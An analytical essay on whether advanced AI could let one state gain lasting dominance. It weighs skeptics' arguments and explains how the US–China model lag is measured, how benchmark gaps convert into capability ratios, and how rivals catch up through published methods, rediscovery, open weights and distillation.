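# Is advanced AI exceptional for the balance of power? The skeptical case and how to judge it

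## What is claimed about AI and the balance of power, and what skeptics deny

The balance of power is the distribution of strength among states and their tendency to act against any state that grows too strong. The reasoning starts from what scholars call anarchy, the absence of any government above states, which means that a state that fears its neighbour must look after itself. Since Thucydides wrote his history of the war between Athens and Sparta, analysts have counted uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power among the causes of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends that tradition to AI.

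Polarity is the number of great powers in a system of states. Europe before 1914 had several and was multipolar, the Cold War had two and was bipolar, and most scholars describe the years after the Soviet collapse of 1991 as unipolar. A hegemon is a state strong enough to dominate the others in its system. Balancing means countering a stronger state by building up one's own strength (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing).

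Napoleon's France faced both imitation and a coalition of rivals. By 1807 it dominated most of the continent, helped by a mass conscript army that the older monarchies could not match. Prussia, beaten at Jena in 1806, spent the following years rebuilding its army, partly by copying the French. After Napoleon's losses in Russia, Prussia joined Russia, Austria, Britain and Sweden in the coalition that won at Leipzig in 1813.

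Many writers now argue that advanced AI could leave rivals no time for that kind of recovery. They consider AI exceptional because it would break the historical pattern by letting one actor gain and keep a dominant lead. Skeptics accept that AI may matter greatly but think it shifts power in ways familiar from earlier technologies.

### The exceptional view as a chain

The argument has four parts, and different writers stress different ones:

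1. One actor gets ahead in AI.
2. The lead lasts or widens.
3. The lead turns into economic and military power.
4. Rivals can neither copy the capability in time nor combine against its owner.

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. The world would be bipolar if China could buy those chips and, at least for a time, unipolar if it could not, because only the United States and its allies would then have such systems. Amodei was unsure whether a unipolar world would last, but thought it might, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. He also did not expect AI parity to mean a stable balance, since China could pull ahead by directing more talent and capital to military uses.

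*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collected statements of this kind and called the position the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect progress to compound once AI does most AI research, so that even a small lead grows. They expect the leader then to use its systems to design and mass-produce weapons, including drone swarms, cyberattacks able to disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to undo mutual assured destruction. The leader could finally halt every other AI program by threat or by force, which would make its position permanent.

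Nuclear weapons make the last two steps much harder. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), point out that a decisive military advantage requires undermining a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. They add that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity.

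Each claim presupposes the ones before it, so moderate doubts compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives the first claim a 70 percent chance of being true, and each later claim a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. But a jump in capability large enough to make a lead last would also make the lead easier to use and harder for rivals to counter, so someone who expects such a jump can reasonably put the later figures close to 100 percent. Much of the dispute is about how large and how sudden the jump would be.

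### Where "decisive strategic advantage" comes from

The end point is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that an actor can achieve its aims against all rivals and keep the lead indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described the mechanism in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom thought one could arise if an agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used it to stop others from catching up.

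The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" dates from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defined it as a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Bostrom was writing about projects, possibly small ones, rather than states. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) wrote that whether a project could gain this advantage depended on its lead over the next project. In past technology races, that lead had ranged from a few months to a few years. Such a lead could be enough if AI capability took off fast enough, because a project that started just behind might still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability in nearly every field).

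Grace published the summary alongside a skeptical reply, in which AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a coalition, and that small groups with an edge do further research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world. Any argument for a decisive advantage therefore depends on AI being an unusual technology, and Christiano thought the only serious candidate for what could make it unusual was a very fast and unexpected change in capability.

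That arithmetic changed when people applied the idea to states instead of projects. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so if its productivity tripled while other countries' stayed the same, it would match the rest of the world combined. On economic size alone, the version about states is far easier to satisfy than the one Christiano attacked. But a state's rivals include other states with nuclear weapons.

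The idea took hold in Washington in the early 2020s. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical account, officials under President Biden came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area) was near and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Those beliefs shaped a policy of denying China advanced chips. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, dates the argument's wider prominence to 2024, when three documents made it. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "robust military superiority". A commission advising the US Congress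 on China recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue adversaries in every contest short of nuclear war, while a strategic monopoly would also upend nuclear deterrence and leave rivals at that state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, because subnuclear dominance, though an enormous change, would still leave rivals with nuclear weapons as a last resort.

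The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race "to achieve global dominance", as Lawfare reports. By then, the meaning of "dominance" had shifted. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, described winning as a world that runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Dominance in this sense is about market share and does not depend on any of the four links. Researchers still use the older meaning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely, but calls it deeply uncertain whether this is technically possible. It adds that foreign governments may fear such an advantage whether or not it is attainable.

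### Which link each skeptic attacks

Few skeptics dispute the whole chain of claims. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, doubts that being "ahead" in AI has a single meaning. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) divides the contest into frontier models (the most capable at a given time), computing power, global technical standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. US firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent, but China may gain ground in cheap models and in machines that use AI. Kahl forecasts two unequal AI powers and no clear winner.

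Others accept that the United States leads but deny that its lead will last. In his Asia Society essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin states that the gap between US and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while the United States was tightening its chip controls. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, likewise put China's top models only months behind. Graylin also cites a leaderboard on which four of the six most-used models were Chinese, but usage depends on price as well as ability, so it is weak evidence of who is at the frontier.

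The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the claim that a lead converts into power. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) ties national power to how widely an economy uses a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect the economic effects to arrive slowly for similar reasons. Graylin applies the point to armed forces, which need models that have been tested, certified and built into operations.

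The precedent most often cited for how rivals would respond is the atomic bomb. The American monopoly lasted four years, and Soviet spying helped to end it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's inference that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, and that rival teams would stay close behind. Mateusz questions whether superiority gives control at all, since the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose the governments it wanted. Those cases are only partly relevant, because an actor that only wanted to stop rival AI programs would not need to govern anyone.

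The precedent of the bomb also holds only if the leader's advantage is not immediately decisive. The analyst Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length, expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind an American superintelligence "unless the DSA [decisive strategic advantage] is decisive immediately". Graylin makes nearly the same exception, writing that the advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless the leader used it at once in an all-out strike, which Graylin expects would bring devastating retaliation. Both writers therefore depend on nuclear deterrence holding, and they leave open what a very short lead could achieve if it failed.

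### A weak thesis and a strong one

The weak skeptical thesis is that AI matters greatly, but in familiar ways. "I am not a skeptic of AI," Wang writes, "I am a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage." Kahl, Graylin and Ding also hold some form of this thesis, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, who count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Electricity transformed economies and armies without giving global dominance to whoever first built a power station.

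The strong skeptical thesis is that AI changes little. It would be true if progress stalled soon or if AI systems proved unreliable wherever the stakes were high, but it has become hard to defend. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that US planners used AI to select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. Such evidence refutes the strong thesis but not the weak one, because rivals can adopt AI targeting too. People also often make the reverse mistake of treating evidence that Chinese models are close behind as a reason to think AI unimportant, when it supports only the weak thesis.

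Someone can also believe in fast catch-up without being a skeptic. Späth observes that open models (whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run) close the gap to the frontier within months, and treats this as the great equalizer for second-tier states. But Späth still calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post".

### Fast spread, slow adoption

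Skeptics argue both that AI spreads too fast for any lead to last and that it spreads too slowly for any lead to bring an advantage. These claims seem contradictory mostly because writers use the word "diffusion" for two processes. One is the spread of a capability from the leading state to its rivals, and the other is the adoption of a technology by firms, agencies and armed forces within one state. (Trump administration officials also use the word for the export of American hardware and software.) A capability can reach a rival state within three months and still take ten years to change how factories work in either country.

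So the two claims are compatible. Whether they reinforce each other is less obvious. Call the follower's lag in reaching a capability L, the time the leader then needs to put it to use A₁, and the time the follower needs A₂. The leader's head start in actual use is

L + A₂ − A₁.

If the follower develops a capability three months after the leader and both take two years to adopt it, the leader still has it in use three months earlier, so slow adoption alone does not shorten the lead. If the leader takes two years but the follower takes only 18 months, the follower has the capability in use three months before the leader; if the follower takes three years, the leader's head start grows to 15 months. Slow adoption makes differences in adoption speed matter more than differences in invention. Skeptics who rely on slow adoption therefore also need to show that the follower adopts at least as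 quickly. Kahl and Mitre offer part of that argument, pointing to China's lead in installing industrial robots and to the Pentagon's slow procurement.

### What would confirm or break each link

Most of the claims are open to evidence, though some of it would arrive late.

| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| One actor gets ahead | One state leads at once in models, chips and applications | Leadership divides by field or keeps changing hands |
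| The lead lasts or widens | Followers' lag grows as AI does more of the research | The lag stays flat or shrinks despite chip controls |
| The lead becomes power | The leader's productivity and fielded forces pull away from its rivals' | States with slightly older models gain as much, or more |
| Rivals cannot copy or combine | Chip denial holds, and nuclear forces become vulnerable to a first strike | Theft, open models or home-made chips close the gap; retaliation stays credible; coalitions form |

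The record so far is stronger evidence against some versions of the exceptional view than others. Several years of close pursuit count against the claim that early leads in AI last. They do little to refute the claim that the break will come only when AI takes over AI research, because people who hold that view would have expected much the same short lags until then. The trend in the lag is more informative than its current size, but a lag measured in months can hide a growing gap in capability. If progress doubles in speed while the follower stays three months behind, the capability gap doubles too.

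## Measuring how far behind the followers are

The claim that an AI lead lasts or widens is a claim about lag, the time between the leader's reaching a level of capability and a follower's reaching the same level. Measuring it takes four steps:

1. Choose a scale that gives every model a score.
2. Note the follower's score and the date of its release.
3. Find the first date on which one of the leader's models had that score or a higher one.
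4. Subtract the earlier date from the later.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) followed these steps for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot published the model's weights (its trained parameters) on 4 November 2026. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The lag was 64 days, counted from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model at that level.

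Every step involves a choice that can change the answer. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and counting from that day gives a lag of 52 days instead of 64. A lag also grows until the follower releases something better. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. Lags measured on release day therefore show the follower at its closest. A follower that released a model every three months, each one 64 days behind on its first day, would be about 110 days behind on average.

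The follower's score rarely matches one of the leader's exactly, either. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) lists three ways to deal with this. Counting from the leader's model with the next higher score gives a shorter lag, and counting from the one with the next lower score gives a longer lag. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models smooths out the jumps but can hide a real break in the trend.

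The same article distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and nearly all published figures are of this kind. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. It matters more to a state that wants to know how long its lead will last, but it is a forecast. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and scaling01's trend line projects that Chinese models will catch up with it in March 2027, 11 months later. The backward-looking gap at the time of writing was about five months.

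### The main measurements

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, in data up to December 2025.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models from any country have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The two averages don't show that the lag fell from seven months to four, because they cover different periods and different groups of models. The groups differ because some of China's strong models are closed and some open models are American.

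The lag of any single model is much less certain than these averages. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But K2.6's uncertainty range runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is close to the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the top is above that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. The errors in different models' scores are probably somewhat correlated, which would make the lag less uncertain than this comparison suggests. Even so, a difference of a month or two between single releases doesn't mean much.

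The longest recent estimate of the gap comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, which it committed to before seeing the results. It kept two of them private so that developers could not train on them. It also ran the model on its own rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that a faulty setup was not holding the model back. A US agency has an interest in how a Chinese rival scores, but these precautions leave it little room to tilt the result.

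Raschka's figures for the lag of open models are shorter, and they rise before they fall. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Raschka also found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on release in December 2026, which put it about three months behind its Chinese counterpart.

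Other measurements from 2026 fall between Raschka's and CAISI's. In a September report, Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking.

### How CAISI turns test results into a score

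CAISI borrowed its method from exam design, where it goes by the name of item response theory. The problem there is to compare students who have sat papers of differing difficulty. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and estimates two sets of numbers together: a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is

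p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The further θ rises above δ, the closer p comes to 1.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so the single number θ₁ − θ₂ describes the gap between them on every task.

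CAISI reports capability in points, like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by 10, so 200 points multiply them by about three, which is the figure CAISI gives. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, had 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. CAISI's margin of error was 28 points on each score, so the true multiple could plausibly be from 11 to 18.

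If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 14, so it solves the task about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek's model solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 percent of the time. The gap nearly vanishes on an easy task. If DeepSeek's model succeeds 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds more than 99 percent of the time.

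The choice of tasks therefore largely determines whether a gap is visible. Both models scored 96 percent in one mathematics competition, which would suggest that they were equal. On CAISI's unpublished software test, in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, they scored 78 and 44 percent. The odds ratio between those two scores is only 4.5, not 14, because a benchmark's average includes tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail, which reduce the measured difference.

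The method's main weakness is that it assumes a single capability explains all the results. A model that is excellent at web design and poor at mathematics gets a middling θ that describes neither ability well. CAISI reduces this problem by giving each of its five fields equal weight, but that choice is a judgement about which abilities matter.

### Two releases that changed expectations

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI had released the first prominent one, o1-preview, 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, whose chips most American labs use, fell 17 percent, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. R1 was cheap and capable, so investors worried that frontier AI might need fewer chips.

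Experts disagreed about how much R1 had changed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost fit the usual fall in prices. On that reading, R1 was in line with an existing trend. R1 still briefly matched the top American model on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. That was in February 2025, and American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). No Chinese model has ever led on Epoch's index, which uses tests instead of votes.

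By mid-2026 most American policymakers and AI executives believed China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead*. Moonshot cast doubt on that belief on 16 July by announcing Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that it planned to release as open weights. In users' votes, K3 beat every American model at building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months, as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*. Investors had worried in 2025 about demand for chips, but the new worry was about the American labs, because K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and, in Axios's view, threatened the labs' prices and enormous valuations.

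K3 soon looked less impressive on harder tests. It solved about 39 percent of the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put K3 at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

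Opinion then swung back as American labs released a run of strong models in September and October, while Chinese labs released little that drew attention. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("Chinese models went quiet for two months: has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes growing doubts in China about whether the gap had closed, and a suspicion that Chinese progress had depended on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). K3.1 Pro eased the doubts in late October. Artificial Analysis calculated that releasing the model's weights openly would cut the gap between the best open and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to three.

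Six weeks later the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index between versions, which may explain part of the swing. But we should expect some swing when both sides improve in jumps, because the gap narrows when the follower releases a model and widens when the leader does. Announcements that China has caught up tend to come just after a Chinese release, when the gap is smallest, so the average gap over several releases is a better guide.

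### Where the figures mislead

Developers choose the benchmarks they publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of two months rather than eight. DeepSeek could get that result without falsifying anything, because V4 Pro did well on the tests in its report and worse on several that the report left out, including the two that CAISI had kept private. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, which means its odds of success were about three times as high.

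Moonshot's launch figures for K3 had a similar slant. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent (carrying out a task over many steps with software tools), and that none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics.

Independent indexes avoid this bias, but they too depend on somebody's choice of tests. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so it is closer to a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch's index works more like CAISI's method and infers from the results how hard each benchmark is. The lag of a single model, Kimi K3, depends heavily on which of them one uses:

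| Scale and method | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Progress Index, from the release of the weights | 3.1 |
| Epoch's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch's index, trend lines | 6.1 |

The Progress Index figure is Raschka's. The others come from scaling01, who had to estimate a preliminary Epoch score for K3 from the results available in its first days. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on Epoch's index. Epoch's and CAISI's figures deserve more weight in a dispute about the balance of power, because a dominant lead would have to come from tasks that are hard for everyone, and their methods separate the models on those tasks.

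All of these figures compare only models the public can use. Anthropic's own staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, only on 9 June. Counting from June instead of February will make any follower's lag in reaching this level three and a half months shorter. Chinese labs may hold models back as well, but scaling01 argues that American labs test for safety more thoroughly before release, which would make their delay longer. Public comparisons therefore probably understate the American lead. They also compare single copies of models, so they don't account for how many copies each country has the chips to run.

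Percentages cause a different kind of error. Stanford University's AI Index reported in April 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent. According to The Next Web, that figure comes from Arena scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

But Arena scores are Elo ratings, which have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing which answers people prefer. Only the difference in points is meaningful. A lead of 39 points gives odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so people should prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, K3's 48-point lead over Claude Fable 5 in web design, which The Decoder called a wide margin, means that voters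 preferred K3's page about 57 percent of the time.

The AI Index's comparison with the past is even less reliable. It compared the 2.7 percent figure with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those earlier gaps were in a different unit, the share of test questions answered correctly.

A gap in the percentage of correct answers can shrink because the follower is catching up, or only because both sides are nearing the top of the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90 percent. The gap was only six points, but DeepSeek's model gave two and a half times as many wrong answers. The same caution applies to Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a record-low 6 percent gap in June 2026, reported in ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and to the gap of around 3 percent in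 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

### From months to capability

How much more the leader's models can do at a given lag depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If capability doubles at regular intervals, the leader's advantage over a follower is

capability ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time).

The formula needs a measure of capability for which doubling is meaningful. The best available is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates it. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for humans, and find the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

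Time horizons have been growing faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. After METR updated its estimates in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

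The table shows what different lags mean at the old pace and at the new one.

| Lag | Ratio if capability doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |

A follower that stayed seven months behind would have gone from half the leader's time horizon to about a quarter. If the leader's best model could handle 28-hour tasks, for example, the follower's best model would now handle tasks of about seven hours.

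The gap can grow even when the lag shrinks. Suppose a follower cut its lag from seven months to four while the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6. The ratio would rise slightly, from 2.0 to 2.2, because the follower would have to cut its lag to 3.6 months to keep the ratio at 2. This is presumably what thezvi meant by writing of K3's lag that "the months are denser now". Epoch's index gives a similar impression. In early 2026 open models trailed by four months and eight points, about as many points as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which it released more than eight months apart.

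This weakens an argument common among skeptics. If Graylin is right that the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three, the US lost real advantage even at the faster pace of progress, but a fall from seven months to four would not mean such a loss. Raschka's measurements support Graylin's claim that the gap shrank, but not the size of the change. With Greenblatt's doubling time for 2025, R1's lag of 130 days gives a ratio of about 1.9. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days gives 1.5, and its lag of 93 days in December gives 1.8. CAISI's estimate of eight months would put the 2026 ratio well above 4. The evidence firmly supports a lag of months, not years, but it does not settle whether the gap in capability is shrinking.

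These ratios are rough, because they combine a lag from one scale with a doubling time from another. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, which is where AI has improved fastest. Its November 2026 update also included work that calls for judgement, on which the best models did poorly. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The formula gives no meaningful ratio for such work, because a leader whose models cannot yet do it has no advantage in it over a follower seven months behind.

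## How rivals catch up, with AI and with earlier technologies

OpenAI withheld the size and training method of GPT-4 in March 2023, and the leading American labs have since kept most of their methods, and the weights of their best models, secret. Chinese labs have still stayed only months behind. A capability can spread between states through published methods, independent rediscovery, open weights, distillation, the movement of staff and espionage. A government that wants to lengthen its lead needs to know which of these matter most, because it can block some of them but do almost nothing about others.

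### Published methods and independent rediscovery

Followers who can read a published method don't have to find out for themselves what works. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how to train one. DeepSeek worked out a method within about four months and published it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and a stock of problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the program gave each answer a reward r, in the simplest case 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training algorithm then compared each answer with its group:

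A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes reasoning more likely if its answer has a positive A and less likely if the A is negative. If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its A is about 3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem influences training the most. DeepSeek trained one version this way without human-written solutions, and that version's score on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a small model on a number puzzle for about $30 in computing.

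A leader can close this channel only for its own discoveries. OpenAI did so, and its secrecy gained it 130 days. Closing the channel completely would require every lab that finds a method to keep it secret, including followers that attract staff and customers by publishing. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and Hatz cites Katja Grace's conclusion that these efforts had limited or ambiguous success. A halt in publication can also reveal secret work. American journals stopped printing fission papers during the war, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the gap and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

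Followers can also find a method or result for themselves. In October 2026, two AI companies separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. It held that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes at least 2^(δn) steps for n variables, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI published its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), uses an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input, so the algorithm cannot have come from OpenAI's paper. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

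A simple model shows why rediscovery can be fast even when each rival is slow. Suppose that k rival labs work independently, that each would need T months on average to find an idea, and that the idea is equally likely to come in any month. The first of them then finds it after an average of

T / k months.

If four labs would each need 20 months on average to find an idea alone, the first of them should find it after about five months, which is the 20 months divided by the number of labs. Real labs try many of the same approaches, which makes the wait longer, but news that something is possible makes it shorter.

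Secrecy rules cannot stop rivals from rediscovering what a leader has found. The leader can only slow them, mainly by denying them the chips they need for experiments. The October case is weak evidence about distant followers, since OpenAI and Anthropic are near-equals with plenty of chips.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals get the finished model without having to know how to train it or pay for the training. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has been available to any state with suitable hardware since the company published its weights. The hardware requirement does limit who can run it. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, so running it takes a server full of high-end chips.

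Open weights do little to help China catch up with the United States, because the best American models are closed and the best open ones are Chinese. They mostly help everyone else, including American companies. Nearly 200 US start-ups urged their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Open weights therefore matter more for the gap between the two leading states and the rest than for the gap between the two leaders.

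A lab can close the channel by keeping its next model's weights private, and Beijing could order Chinese labs to do so, but nobody can recall weights that are already public. Clark points out that most AI policy ideas assume a government can intervene through a small number of companies, and that this assumption no longer holds once the weights of a model as strong as K3 are public.

### Distillation and the case against Moonshot

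Distillation lets a follower learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In the same post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

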